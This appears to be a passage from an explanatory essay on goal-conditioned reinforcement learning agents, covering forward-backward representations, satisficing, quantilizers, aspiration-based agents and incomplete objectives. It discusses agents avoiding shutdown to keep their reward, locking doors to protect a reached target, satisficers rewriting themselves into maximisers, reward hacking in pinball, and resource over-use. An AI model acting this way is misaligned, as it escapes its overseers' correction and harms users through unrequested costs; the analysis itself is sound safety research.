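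where Q(s, a) is the value of starting with action a, and the expectation is over states in the training data. The agent takes whichever action makes F(s, a, z)ᵀ z largest. During pretraining, the program draws task vectors at random and adjusts F and B until the predicted visits are consistent from one step to the next, so nobody has to supply a real task. As Di Ventura and colleagues explain, Touati and Ollivier proved in 2021 that the resulting policy is optimal for any bounded reward if the factorisation is exact.

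A target state is one of these rewards. Setting r to 1 at g and 0 elsewhere gives z = ρ(g)B(g). Multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change the best policy, so the user can simply enter B(g). For the three layouts in the previous section, which were worth 1, 0.9 and 0, the task vector is

z = ρ(g₁)B(g₁) + 0.9 · ρ(g₂)B(g₂).

The same agent can take either a point or a weighted mixture as its target, with no further training. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues, 2026) tests goal-reaching with a reward of 1 within a distance of 0.2 from a chosen point, and computes the task vector with the same formula it uses for any other reward.

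The factors of ρ are easy to overlook, but a user who omits them and averages B(g₁) and B(g₂) in effect gives each layout a reward inversely proportional to its frequency in the training data. If the first layout is ten times as common as the second, the agent will treat the second as worth ten times as much.

### Why a mixed goal needs its own policy

Suppose the user would be equally happy with round or square tables, and the agent must choose one of three suppliers. The first has a 60 per cent chance of delivering round tables, and the second has a 60 per cent chance of delivering square ones. The third has a 40 per cent chance of delivering round tables and a 40 per cent chance of delivering square ones. Otherwise, each delivers nothing. The third is best, with an 80 per cent chance of satisfying the user, but like plan C in the battery example, it isn't the best choice for any single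 target. An agent that alternates between the two single-target policies, or chooses between them at random, will therefore never select it.

The general reason is that the best achievable value,

V*(r) = max over π of Σ M^π(s, s⁺) · r(s⁺),

is a maximum of functions that are each linear in r, and such a maximum is convex. For any two rewards and any weight w between 0 and 1,

V*(w r₁ + (1 − w) r₂) ≤ w V*(r₁) + (1 − w) V*(r₂).

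With equal weights on round and square tables, the left-hand side is 0.4 (half of the 80 per cent) and the right-hand side is 0.6, which is what the user could expect if the agent found out which tables she needed before ordering. If she can't tell the agent in time, it needs a policy for the mixture. A forward-backward agent has one, at least in principle, because F takes the task vector as an input and so describes a different policy for each mixture.

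However, behaviour doesn't change smoothly with the weights. Bagatella and colleagues describe a world with one state and two actions, in which a forward-backward agent always takes the action with the higher reward. A tiny change in the user's weights can reverse its choice. Where the choice reverses, both actions are worth almost the same to her, so a slight error in the weights does her little harm.

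### What a short task vector loses

The task vector z normally has far fewer entries (d) than there are states, and the agent can't distinguish two rewards that have the same z. With 104 states and d = 20, at least 84 independent changes to the reward function leave z unchanged.

A point target suffers from this as well. Zheng, Teyssier and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, give a formula for the reward that the agent implicitly pursues when it receives z:

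r̂(s) = B(s)ᵀ E[BBᵀ]⁻¹ z.

If z is B(g), states whose B resembles B(g) earn nearly as much reward as the target. So a forward-backward agent with one target may give partial credit to a room with eleven chairs, whereas the all-or-nothing reward would give it none. But the credit depends on which states the network represents as similar destinations, and these may not be the states the user considers nearly as good.

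Di Ventura and colleagues measured such errors in a grid of 104 squares, small enough to compute every quantity exactly. As d grew, the factorisation error shrank, but the error in learning F and B grew. They compared forward-backward representations with two methods that assume rewards are weighted sums of fixed features, and found total errors of comparable size. They conclude that designers can only trade one source of error for another.

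Larger problems appear in more realistic settings. The successor measure adds up visits, so it can't be negative. But when Zheng and colleagues trained forward-backward agents on a simulated walking robot, many of the agents' estimates were negative and others were enormous. Enlarging the original networks didn't help, but redesigning them and keeping the agent's choices close to its training data produced more plausible values. Jeen removed all the leftward moves from a set of training data and asked agents to reach two places. A standard forward-backward agent reached neither after a million learning steps, because it overvalued moves it had never seen. A more cautious version reached both. Each of these tasks had a single target, so giving up richer instructions wouldn't have prevented the failure.

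### Objectives that are not sums of rewards

Suppose a robot picks one of two doors each morning and guards it all day. The user wants it to choose at random, with equal odds, so that nobody can predict which door is unguarded. She can't get this by assigning a reward to each door, because a robot that chooses at random earns the average of the two rewards, which is never more than it would earn by always guarding the door with the larger reward.

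Bagatella and colleagues handle such wishes with general utilities, which can be any differentiable function f(M) of the successor measure. An ordinary reward is the special case where f is a weighted sum. Standard forward-backward agents can fail on other utilities because they may learn only policies that always take the same action in the same state. The soft version adds a bonus for randomness, so better actions are more likely but every action remains possible. The length of the task vector, which is always less than 1, controls how random the behaviour is, from almost random near 0 to the nearly deterministic behaviour of the standard method near 1.

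They proved that, with exact representations, for any such objective some task vector comes as close as the user likes to the best possible value. The proof doesn't identify that vector. In their experiments, the program sampled 1,024 task vectors, estimated the successor measure for each and kept the one with the highest f. The following scores come from a simple world in which the agent's first action determines where it stays. Both agents used a separately trained model to estimate the successor measure, and the scores are averages over three seeds.

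| Objective | Standard forward-backward | Soft forward-backward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Reaching a target | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Imitating a deterministic agent | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Imitating a random agent | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Exploring as widely as possible | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| Earning reward under a constraint | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| Robust performance | 0.79 | 0.96 |

The soft agent performed no worse on single targets. Its result under a constraint is uncertain (±0.52), and both agents scored 0 on that task without the separate model.

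Bagatella and colleagues then tested both agents in four standard simulated environments with more complicated movement. When the objective was to spread visits over as many combinations of state and action as possible, the soft agent scored between 15.5 and 19.1 and the standard one between 9.9 and 11.7. When only the states counted, the ranges were 11.2 to 14.4 and 10.8 to 13.4. Much of the advantage therefore comes from varying the actions, and a user who cares only about which states the agent visits would gain less.

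### What a reward over states cannot express

Some instructions have no equivalent reward, even when the user doesn't want any randomness. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an agent on a grid whose state is just its position. The user wants it to keep moving in the same direction but doesn't mind which, so she would accept four policies: always north, always south, always east or always west. No reward makes exactly these four the best. If north and east are both best moves from every square, zigzagging between them is as good as going straight.

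Adding the agent's first direction to its state would solve this problem, much as an automaton does for the order of mopping and arranging chairs. So whether a reward can express a wish depends on what the designers put in the state.

The result also matters for satisficing. Abel and colleagues treat one kind of task as a set of acceptable policies, which a reward can express in two ways. A strict reward makes all acceptable policies equally good and every other policy worse. A looser reward can score some acceptable policies higher than others, as long as they all beat the unacceptable ones. For example, an agent might pass through two corridors, each with a shortcut, for a user who will tolerate one shortcut but not two. No strict reward can express this, because if taking the shortcut is as good as not taking it in each corridor, taking both is as good as taking neither. A looser reward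 can add a small penalty for each shortcut, but then the agent prefers to take none, although the user was indifferent between none and one.

Abel and colleagues also randomly generated sets of acceptable policies for small worlds, typically with four states and three actions, and tested 200 sets at each setting. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and the proportion without one rose as the acceptable policies became more different from each other. Their algorithm can quickly determine whether a suitable reward exists and construct one if it does, but only for a known environment. Two environments can each have a suitable reward even when no single reward works in both.

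These results cover only finite worlds and policies without randomness, and they don't show how often real users have such wishes. The preferences about chairs and water are about the finished meeting room, so a reward over states can express them as long as the state includes everything relevant, such as the number of people who come.

### What richer instructions demand of the user

A user can specify a target state with a single picture. To give a forward-backward agent a whole reward function, someone has to score states. In practice, as Zheng and colleagues describe, the program estimates z from a small sample of states with known rewards. This works badly when good states are rare. If only one recorded room in ten thousand is suitable, a random sample of a hundred will almost certainly contain none, so every score and every entry in z will be 0. A user with one picture of a suitable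 room could have used B(g) as z directly.

Example states are easier to provide than scores, but Nasiriany and colleagues needed 30 to 50 of them for a task, or 30 to 50 pairs of states per object for longer tasks. The examples also have to vary in the right ways. If the jug is in the same place in all of a user's photographs, the fitted Gaussian will have almost no spread in the jug's position, and the agent will treat that position as important. And examples of success don't directly show how bad different failures are.

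Writing a reward function by hand requires the user to put a number on everything that matters. Abel and colleagues cite an earlier remark that it is hard to assign a meaningful value to a scuffed wall or a clean fork on the floor. They also cite work in which careful designers wrote rewards that led to unintended behaviour, and evidence that when people score an agent as it acts, their scores tend to depend on its whole policy and not just on its current state. But the formula for z assumes that each state has a fixed score.

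General utilities require even more, because Bagatella and colleagues' method needs the objective as an explicit formula, and few people could write one for a meeting room.

An easier option is to enter a few pictures with a score for each. The program then corrects for how common each state is in the training data and computes the task vector as a weighted sum of the pictures' B vectors. With three pictures, showing eleven, twelve and thirteen chairs, the user could indicate that twelve isn't the only acceptable number. The agent would still have no guidance for a building with only nine chairs, unless the network happens to represent nine chairs as a similar destination.

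## Why does an agent with one target push too hard, and can it be told to stop at good enough?

The assistant can't tell from a picture of the meeting room, even with a score attached, how much it may spend on arranging the room. The earlier bounds on the loss from collapse don't account for this, because they rest on the assumption that plans differ only in their outcomes. Real plans also use up money, time and other people's patience, and an agent that ignores this can easily over-commit to its target.

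### How a target hides the price of success

In this invented example, the target is twelve chairs in the room by three o'clock, and the user would pay 100 units for that. In the basic plan, the assistant carries the chairs in from next door. The porter plan adds a porter on standby in case a door is locked. The van plan adds a van of spare chairs waiting outside.

| Plan | Cost | Chance of success | Score from the target alone | Net value to the user |
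|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 94 |
| Porter | 10 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 89 |
| Van | 1,000 | 0.991 | 0.991 | −900.9 |

The all-or-nothing reward doesn't include cost, so even the smallest improvement in the chance of success justifies any cost. The agent chooses the van, which costs 990 units more than the porter plan and raises the chance of success by one in a thousand, whereas the user would choose the basic plan.

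If V is what success is worth to the user, a dearer plan is better for her only when

V > (extra cost) / (extra chance of success).

Moving from the basic plan to the porter plan makes sense if V is above 9/0.04 = 225, and moving from there to the van makes sense if V is above 990/0.001 = 990,000. An agent given only the target behaves as if V were infinite. The designers could fix this example by rewarding arrival with 100 and subtracting the costs, but somebody would have to supply the 100 and the list of costs, because the target specifies neither.

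Discounting penalises only delay. With a discount factor of 0.99, each extra step reduces the agent's score by 1 per cent, so the agent will spend any sum to arrive one step sooner. It will also accept some risk of failure to save time, as it did when it took the risky ten-step route. Discounting can also restrain the agent. If the van takes one step longer to arrange than the porter, the van plan scores only 0.991 × 0.99 ≈ 0.981 and the agent settles for the porter. But this restraint is accidental, because the discount factor doesn't reflect what the user thinks of vans.

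The agent may also keep using resources after it reaches the target. If the episode doesn't end there and the agent earns 1 for every step the room stays as pictured, its discounted total is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. A 1 per cent chance at each step that someone clears the chairs away for good cuts this to about 50, so the agent has a strong reason to lock the door.

Hansson and Mayer (1988), in *The Optimality of Satisficing Solutions*, come close to this argument when they discuss search programs that guarantee the shortest path to a goal. They point out that real users care about more than the length of the path. They imagine a general choosing between two colonels, one who promises a brilliant and safe battle plan in three days and one who promises a somewhat risky plan in three hours. If both plans were finished, the general would almost certainly take the first, but he has to choose a colonel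 before either plan exists, and if time is short he may have to choose the faster one. They also consider an agent that doesn't care what resources it uses. They decline to call it a problem-solver, because it would be satisfied with a program that never finishes.

They also show that an agent that does care about its resources can't guarantee the best solution either. To verify that a route is the best, it has to examine alternatives, which uses up resources. A solution found without that checking would have been better. So an agent that insists on being certain it has done best will do worse by its user's standards.

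### When should an agent give up on a goal?

Another line of research asked how long an agent should stick to a goal once it has adopted one. In *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, Rao and Georgeff (1991) described agents in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions, where an intention is something the agent has committed itself to bringing about. They distinguished three strategies for dropping one:

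- Under blind commitment, the agent drops an intention only when it has achieved it.
- Under single-minded commitment, it also drops an intention that it no longer believes achievable.
- Under open-minded commitment, it also drops an intention that it no longer desires.

Suppose the caretaker has gone home with the only key to the chair store. A blindly committed assistant keeps trying the door, while a single-minded one gives up when it concludes there is no other way in. If someone cancels the meeting instead, only an open-minded assistant stops fetching chairs.

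An agent with a target-state reward persists in a way that resembles single-minded commitment. As long as it sees any chance of reaching the target, options that preserve that chance score higher than those that don't. When the chance falls to zero, all options score the same, so the reward gives the agent no guidance, not even to stop. The agent can't be open-minded unless the user withdraws the target, because it has no record of a desire behind the target that it could check. Even open-mindedness wouldn't necessarily rule out the van, since the user still wants the chairs. To rule it out, the agent would have to ask whether it still wants the chairs if getting them takes the van.

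Giving up too readily also has drawbacks. Kinny and Georgeff studied this in 1991 with a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid in which holes appear and disappear and the agent scores points by reaching them in time. They compared bold agents, which finish a whole plan before reconsidering, with cautious agents, which reconsider at every opportunity. They varied how fast the world changed and how long planning took, and measured effectiveness as the share of available points each agent scored.

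Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious agents wasted time reconsidering plans that were still good. Caution became more useful as the world changed faster, because a bold agent would keep walking towards a hole that had gone and ignore a better one that had opened nearby. In a hypothetical case where a hole is twenty steps away, each step takes one unit of time and planning takes two, a bold agent that plans once arrives after 22 units, while a cautious agent that plans again before every step arrives after 60. The cautious agent gains nothing from the extra 38 units if the hole stays where it is, and it may arrive after the hole has gone.

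A goal-conditioned agent constantly reconsiders its route but never its target, so it fits neither side of this comparison. Its trained policy picks a new action in every state, which takes very little computation because the hard work was done in training. This is why it copes well when someone leaves a trolley in the corridor. Kinny and Georgeff's results are a reason to let the agent keep a target through minor changes of circumstance, but they don't show how many resources it should use to reach that target, since their agents lost points by being slow and had no resource limit to exceed.

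### What a threshold does and doesn't limit

The economist Herbert Simon introduced the idea of satisficing in the 1950s. He argued that people and firms can't compare every possible option, so they look at options one after another and take the first that meets some standard. This usually leads to unremarkable choices, but mostly because people think of unremarkable options first, not because the standard excludes extravagant ones.

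In the chair example, if the user says that a 95 per cent chance of success is enough, all three plans qualify, including the van. An agent that thinks of the basic plan first will stop there, but one that lists all the plans and picks one at random will hire the van a third of the time. The user could add that the agent should take the cheapest plan that qualifies. Hansson and Mayer describe a similar approach called satisficing search, in which a program looks for any acceptable solution, such as any proof of a theorem, while trying to keep computing time low. This approach works well for costs that somebody has listed. The next section covers unlisted costs.

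Giving an agent a fixed amount to produce doesn't stop it from trying to become more certain that it has produced that amount. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines an AI system whose goal is to make a fixed number of paperclips. After making them, it can never be completely sure that it counted correctly, so it has a reason to keep counting.

The same thing could happen when an assistant counts chairs. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a room which looks finished is one chair short. Each count takes 0.1 units of value from the user and has a 90 per cent chance of revealing any shortage, which the assistant then fixes. The first count is worth 4.5 units to her, the second about 0.45 and the third about 0.045, so she would want two counts. An agent that cares only about the chance of success, and doesn't discount, gains something from every further count,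 so it never stops. The problem appears when the agent has to judge from imperfect sensors whether it has arrived. Standard training environments hide it, because the program compares coordinates and ends the episode.

One way to stop the counting is to apply the threshold to the agent's expected utility. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, defines a satisficer as an agent whose goal is met once its expected utility reaches a set level. If each paperclip is worth 1 and the level is 9, the agent can stop when it is 90 per cent sure of having made ten. But Armstrong argues that such an agent could easily become a maximiser. A maximiser produces at least as much expected utility as a satisficer with the same utility function. So if the satisficer can rewrite its own program, and the task is complicated, turning itself into a maximiser may be the simplest way to reach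 the required level.

Several readers objected that a satisficer already at its level has no reason to become a maximiser. Armstrong replied that it has no reason not to, since both actions satisfy it. Another reader gave a case where it does have a reason. Sally, a satisficer who needs an expected 9 paperclips, enters a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8. If she wins, the host offers her 9, then 10 if she refuses. Sally knows she would accept the 9, so she expects (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which isn't enough. If she becomes a maximiser before the toss, she will hold out for 10 and expect (8 + 10)/2 = 9, which is enough. An agent that chose a complete strategy in advance could do the same without rewriting itself, although in this game it would behave just like a maximiser.

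Much of the disagreement came down to where to put the threshold. If N is the number of paperclips, the two possibilities are

min(E[N], 9) and E[min(N, 9)].

A plan with a one-in-a-million chance of making ten million paperclips, and otherwise none, makes 10 paperclips in expectation. The formula on the left therefore gives it full marks, even though it almost always fails. The formula on the right gives it 0.000009, far below the score for a plan certain to make nine. But an agent using the formula on the right is still maximising a bounded utility, so it again has a reason to keep counting its paperclips. One reader suggested a cruder version, worth 1 above the threshold and 0 below it. This is the all-or-nothing target reward with "at least this good" in place of an exact state.

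Armstrong's argument shows only that the threshold allows a satisficer to become a maximiser, which is a weaker claim than the one in the title. The argument also assumes that the agent can rewrite itself or build other agents, which an ordinary goal-conditioned agent with a fixed network can't do. For simpler agents, the remaining problem is that many plans meet the threshold, and it provides no basis for choosing among them.

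### Choosing at random from ordinary plans

Simon's satisficer usually behaves moderately because it starts with ordinary options. Jessica Taylor's quantilizer makes that starting point explicit, as *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains. The designer chooses a base distribution D over actions, for example one that weights each action by how likely a person is to take it. The agent ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q of D. With q = 0.1, it picks from the best tenth of what people would do.

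This limits expected cost, even for costs that nobody has thought of. If Q(a) is the probability that the quantilizer takes action a, then Q(a) can't be more than D(a)/q, because cutting the distribution down to a fraction q and rescaling it multiplies each surviving probability by at most 1/q. For any cost function c that is never negative,

Σ Q(a) · c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ D(a) · c(a).

A 0.1-quantilizer therefore has an expected cost at most ten times that of acting from the base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most a hundred times. Conversely, any strategy that meets this limit for every possible cost function must keep each action's probability at or below D(a)/q, because that one action might carry the whole cost. A quantilizer achieves the most expected utility within those limits by putting as much probability as possible on the best actions.

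Suppose human assistants would choose the basic plan 90 per cent of the time, the porter plan 9.9 per cent and the van 0.1 per cent. The agent has no information about costs and ranks the plans by their chance of success.

| q | Chance of choosing the van | Expected cost | Limit on expected cost | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 0.1% | 2.89 | 2.89 | 92.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 4.78 | 5.78 | 91.0 |
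| 0.1 | 1% | 19.90 | 28.90 | 79.1 |
| 0.001 | 100% | 1,000 | 2,890 | −900.9 |

Moderate values of q avoid the disaster, but making the agent more selective always leaves the user worse off, because human assistants already weigh costs sensibly and the agent doesn't. A quantilizer is more attractive when people are bad at reaching the target, because picking from their better attempts then helps a lot.

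The method also addresses Armstrong's worry. According to MIRI, a quantilizer is unlikely to hand a job over to a maximiser if doing so is very unusual under its base distribution, D. But the method's safety depends on the choice of D. If ordinary actions already have a high expected harm, a limit of ten times that amount isn't reassuring. MIRI lists this among the weaknesses that Taylor found.

Repeated decisions are another problem for quantilization. An agent that draws each of ten decisions from the best half of its base distribution may produce a particular sequence 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as often as the base distribution would. This doesn't matter if each decision does separate harm and the harms add up, because the expected total then at most doubles. But harms can also combine, as when ten chairs left in a corridor block a fire exit that one chair would not. *Quantilal control for finite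 MDPs* extends quantilization to sequences of decisions in worlds with finitely many states and gives an efficient way to compute the policy, but it assumes that costs are independent from one decision to the next.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, worked out when the guarantee holds and tested it. He split the designer's true reward into an explicit part U, which the agent receives, and an implicit part I, which it doesn't. He assumed that human demonstrations lose no more than k on average through I. The idea, as *When to use quantilization* puts it, is that teachers may forget to mention some failures but shouldn't leave out mistakes that they often make themselves. If I is never positive, the quantilizer's true performance is at least

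E_Q[U] − k/q.

For the chairs, k is 2.89, so with q = 0.1 the user can count on at least 99.0 − 28.9 = 70.1, and she gets 79.1. If the implicit part can be positive without limit, a few very good ordinary actions can offset very bad ones in the average, and the guarantee fails. If there is also no limit on how bad things can get, only pure imitation has a guarantee.

In three simulated tasks, Carey replaced the proper reward with a flawed one. A car that should get out of a valley quickly was rewarded for being far to the right, a hopping robot for leaning forward, and a pinball player for its game score, even if it scored by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer disapproved of. Agents trained to maximise the flawed reward scored highly on it but performed badly by the true measure in all three tasks, and the quantilizers beat them every time. But compared with simply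 imitating the human players, only the most selective quantilizer on the hopping task did substantially better. Quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the car and pinball tasks, although pinball was the one task where the theory offered a guarantee. Carey notes that his agents learned only an approximation of the ideal quantilizer, from a limited number of recorded human games, ranging from 380 for pinball to 3,835 for the hopping robot.

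### Asking for a middling result

A satisficer told to produce at least 14 apples may still produce as many as it can. SatisfIA, a project led by Jobst Heitzig of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, avoids this by giving the agent a particular expected amount to aim for, called an aspiration. In a 2024 account of the method, the agent first uses its model of the world to calculate the lowest and highest expected totals it could achieve, and any aspiration between the two is feasible.

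The simplest way to meet an aspiration is to mix the two extremes, with terrible results. SatisfIA's example is an agent told to restore the average global temperature to its pre-industrial level, which might choose at random between causing an ice age and causing a runaway greenhouse effect. The actual algorithm looks for moderate actions. At each step it picks one action that it expects to fall short of the aspiration or just meet it, with an expected total of e⁻, and another that it expects to meet or exceed it, with e⁺. To reach the aspiration e, it takes the higher one with probability

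p = (e − e⁻) / (e⁺ − e⁻).

It then calculates a new aspiration for the state it reaches and repeats the procedure. If the model predicts the world correctly, the expected total exactly matches the target.

In one of the project's examples, an agent can walk to a market, which always works, or take the bus, which arrives in time with probability 2/3. At the market it can buy three apples or six. Suppose it aspires to an average of four. It can walk and buy six apples with probability 1/3 and three otherwise, or it can take the bus and buy six if it arrives in time. Both plans average four apples, but the agent who takes the bus comes home with nothing a third of the time. If the agent walks, a user who needs four apples for a pie will have too few two-thirds of the time. The guarantee is about the average, so the agent needs another rule to choose between the ways of achieving it.

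Many policies will usually meet an aspiration, while only one or a few will maximise a total, and the project's central idea is to use that freedom to choose safer policies. The early attempts were disappointing. In a test case, the agent had a week to obtain 14 apples and could harvest or eat up to six a day. One safety rule, which kept the aspiration near the middle of the feasible range, made it harvest the maximum on the first two days. Another, which favoured small daily changes, made it do nothing for four days and then harvest the maximum on the last two. SatisfIA attributes these results to rules that evaluate only one step ahead, and proposes others that evaluate the whole task. It also warns that minimising any combined measure of danger would be another case of maximising a flawed objective, so it recommends keeping some randomness.

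Users can also ask for a range, which for a target state could be a chance of success between 0.94 and 0.96. The basic plan falls within this range, and the other two exceed it. But an agent that hires the van with probability 0.96 and otherwise does nothing also falls within it, with a success rate of about 0.951 and an expected cost of 960. An aspiration removes the reason to hire the van but doesn't forbid it. The guarantee depends on an accurate model of the world, and the account covers theory and small examples, leaving learning for later.

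### Is a bounded target safer than an open-ended objective?

Despite these faults, a target state has an advantage over an instruction to produce as much as possible, because it limits how much the agent can gain. Suppose the agent's reward counts a finished room as 100 and subtracts a penalty for effort. With the basic plan available, extra effort can gain the agent at most 5, so it will never accept an added penalty of more than 5. An agent that earns 100 for every room it prepares has no such limit, since there may always be another room worth preparing. A target state limits effort only if the reward includes some penalty for it, however small. Without one, the agent would use any amount of effort to raise its chance of success by even a thousandth.

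How much harm this could do is disputed. Some researchers fear that capable AI systems will seek power because power is useful for almost any goal. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that this reasoning conflates three claims: that certain things, such as money, would help an agent achieve its goals, that agents will pursue those things, and that they will pursue them far enough to disempower humanity permanently. The argument for catastrophe needs the third claim. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

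He applies the same point to imperfect goals. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but not dangerously. Catastrophe would require a much more serious flaw, such as giving far too little weight to avoiding human disempowerment, or having other goals that can outweigh that concern.

This is a good objection to inferring disaster directly from over-commitment. The van plan wastes 999 units compared with the basic plan, but it disempowers nobody. However, Thorstad's bank example works because he has other values to weigh against the money. A reward that is 1 at the target and 0 elsewhere includes no other values, so, taken literally, it gives no weight to human disempowerment. The agents trained on such rewards have mostly been simulated robots and game players, which are harmless because they are too weak to disempower anyone, not because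 they pursue their targets in moderation.

Thorstad expects more capable systems to have better judgement. He told GPT-4o to suppose that its sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave moral reasons. This shows that a language model can supply considerations that its instruction leaves out, which no target-state reward does. The refusal is weak evidence of how the model would act, because a model that gives the right answer in conversation may act differently when pursuing a task with real tools.

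He also criticises a formal argument by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) that most reward functions favour keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. In their example, an agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right, or shut down for good. Each room contains three states, and shutdown is one more. If the agent has a single target, equally likely to be any of these seven states, shutting down is the right move in one case out of seven.

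Thorstad replies that nobody picks an agent's values at random. He could harm an old lady crossing the street in many ways and help her in few, but this doesn't make it likely that he will harm her. He also imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, such as counting sheep. By the theorem's logic, most agents would then go to Dreamland, which would be an easy way to make them safe. If that seems implausible because a sensible agent would see that Dreamland's states are much alike, then counting states is also weak evidence about shutdown.

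The objection about lotteries applies here too, since users choose targets for reasons. But an agent with one target has a simpler reason to avoid shutdown, which doesn't depend on what is optimal under most reward functions. If someone switches it off before it reaches the target, it scores 0. Once it reaches the target, that reason disappears if the episode ends there, but persists if the agent earns reward for every step that it keeps the room as pictured.

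## What happens to everything the target leaves out?

An agent can damage things its target doesn't account for because nobody thought to mention them. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) imagines a machine, the Outcome Pump, that keeps resetting time until a specified outcome occurs. A man in a wheelchair, whose mother is inside a burning building, sets the machine to favour futures in which she is further from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air. If he forbids explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck.

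Each patch excludes one bad route and leaves the others open. The man wants his mother alive, unhurt and not traumatised, and he would prefer that the family dog survive too. Yudkowsky concludes that "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." In a note from May 2024, he adds that the post is about how much information the system's own goal would have to contain, not what an AI system could understand or predict. A system might fully understand what the man wants and still pursue only distance.

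The conclusion is too strong for a machine that only filters futures. Suppose that firefighters have a 10 per cent chance of carrying the mother out, and an explosion has a 0.1 per cent chance of throwing her out. A machine that resets until she is outside selects these routes in proportion to their chances, so the firefighters save her 99 per cent of the time. But if the machine is a thousand times more likely to keep a future in which she lands far away, as she would after the explosion, then the explosion becomes the route about 91 per cent of the time. A goal-conditioned agent instead picks the plan most likely to succeed, however unusual, so it would choose the explosion if that worked slightly more often than a rescue.

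### Goals with other things equal

Wellman and Doyle's weaker reading of a goal, with everything else equal, has a simple formula. Write γ for reaching the goal and β for everything else about the outcome. Then γ is a goal if

(γ, β) ≿ (not γ, β) for every β,

where ≿ means "at least as good as". The same β appears on both sides. An agent with an all-or-nothing target reward instead ranks

(γ, β) above (not γ, β′) for every β and β′,

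so it prefers any outcome that reaches the target to any outcome that doesn't, whatever happens to the rest of the world. It has dropped the clause about other things. Doyle, Shoham and Wellman, in *A Logic of Relative Desire*, object to this reading of goals as "absolute expressions of desirability".

Even under the weaker reading, achieving a goal needn't raise expected utility, because it may change β for the worse. Whether something counts as a goal also depends on the circumstances. In one of Wellman and Doyle's examples, a person prefers to wear a raincoat when out in the rain and prefers not to otherwise, so neither wearing it nor leaving it off is a goal in general. One solution is to name the deeper aim of staying dry.

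Even careful users would leave some things out of the target. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares reward functions to legal contracts, which have gaps because covering every eventuality is impossible or too expensive. It argues that designers should expect such gaps and plan for them.

### What a maximiser does to unmentioned attributes

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines when an incomplete objective does harm. In its model, the user cares about L attributes of the world and wants more of each. The attributes compete for limited resources, so a state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C increases with every attribute. The user gives the agent a proxy, a substitute objective that increases with some of the attributes and ignores the rest. Each attribute i has a minimum value, bᵢ.

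There is a proof that if the agent's optimisation settles on a final state, every unmentioned attribute is at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the agent could reduce that attribute a little, use the freed resources to increase a mentioned one, and score higher. The result isn't necessarily bad, since the lowest possible value might be quite acceptable.

A second theorem gives a necessary and sufficient condition for optimising every incomplete proxy to be ruinous. Under this condition, for any utility level u, however low, optimisation eventually takes the user below u if the floor of an unmentioned attribute is low enough. The condition is that the set of possible states with utility at least u is compact for every u, which roughly means that pushing the world too far in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns can produce this condition, because each further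 gain in a mentioned attribute becomes less valuable while the sacrifices become more painful.

In one example, the designers of a system that recommends content care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. Whichever two of these they put in the system's proxy objective, total utility eventually falls below its starting level.

### A fixed target takes only what it can use

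A target state differs from such a proxy because the agent has no use for more than the target specifies. Suppose an office has ten chairs, with x of them in the meeting room and y in the café. Some may also be broken or in storage, so x + y ≤ 10. The first few chairs in each place matter most, and the user's utility is

U = √x + √y.

| Instruction | Chairs in the room | Chairs left in the café | Utility |
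|---|---|---|---|
| The user's full preference | 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| As many as possible in the room | 10 | 0 | 3.16 |
| Exactly six in the room | 6 | 0 to 4 | 2.45 to 4.45 |

With a target of six, the agent might leave the user almost as well off as possible, or worse off than a maximiser would. The target does better than maximisation as long as at least one usable chair remains in the café. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems don't cover this case, because they require a proxy that always increases with the mentioned attributes, and a seventh chair adds nothing to the target reward.

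If the agent can fetch six chairs quickly and reliably, it has no reason to touch the other four. Breaking things usually takes effort, so they will probably stay where they are. But three things can push y towards 0:

- **Speed.** If the quickest way to get six chairs out is to drag the whole stack and break the bottom four, discounting favours dragging.
- **Certainty.** If each chair has a 1 per cent chance of breaking on the way, six chairs all arrive intact with probability 0.99⁶ ≈ 0.94. Taking the other four along as spares raises this almost to 1.
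- **Usefulness.** If the six chairs need screws, the agent can take them from the other four.

The spare chairs are a poor trade-off for the user. One broken chair would reduce her utility only from 4.45 to 4.24, and having spares raises her expected utility by only about 0.01. If the agent leaves them in the corridor afterwards, the café has no chairs and her utility falls by 2. The target gives the agent no reason to put them back.

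The reasoning behind the first theorem then applies again, with the chance or speed of success replacing the mentioned attribute. Unlike a maximiser, the agent stops taking from y once it is certain to reach the target and no faster route exists.

### Harm on the way to the target

A complete target state would include the café chairs if the agent's sensors covered the café, but it would still leave out how the agent reaches that state. An assistant that knocks over a visitor at half past two can leave the room in the same state at three o'clock as one that doesn't.

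Wellman and Doyle's definition can handle this because it allows an outcome to be a whole history rather than just its final state. A target-state reward can handle it only if the state includes a record of past events, such as the automaton's record of the mopping.

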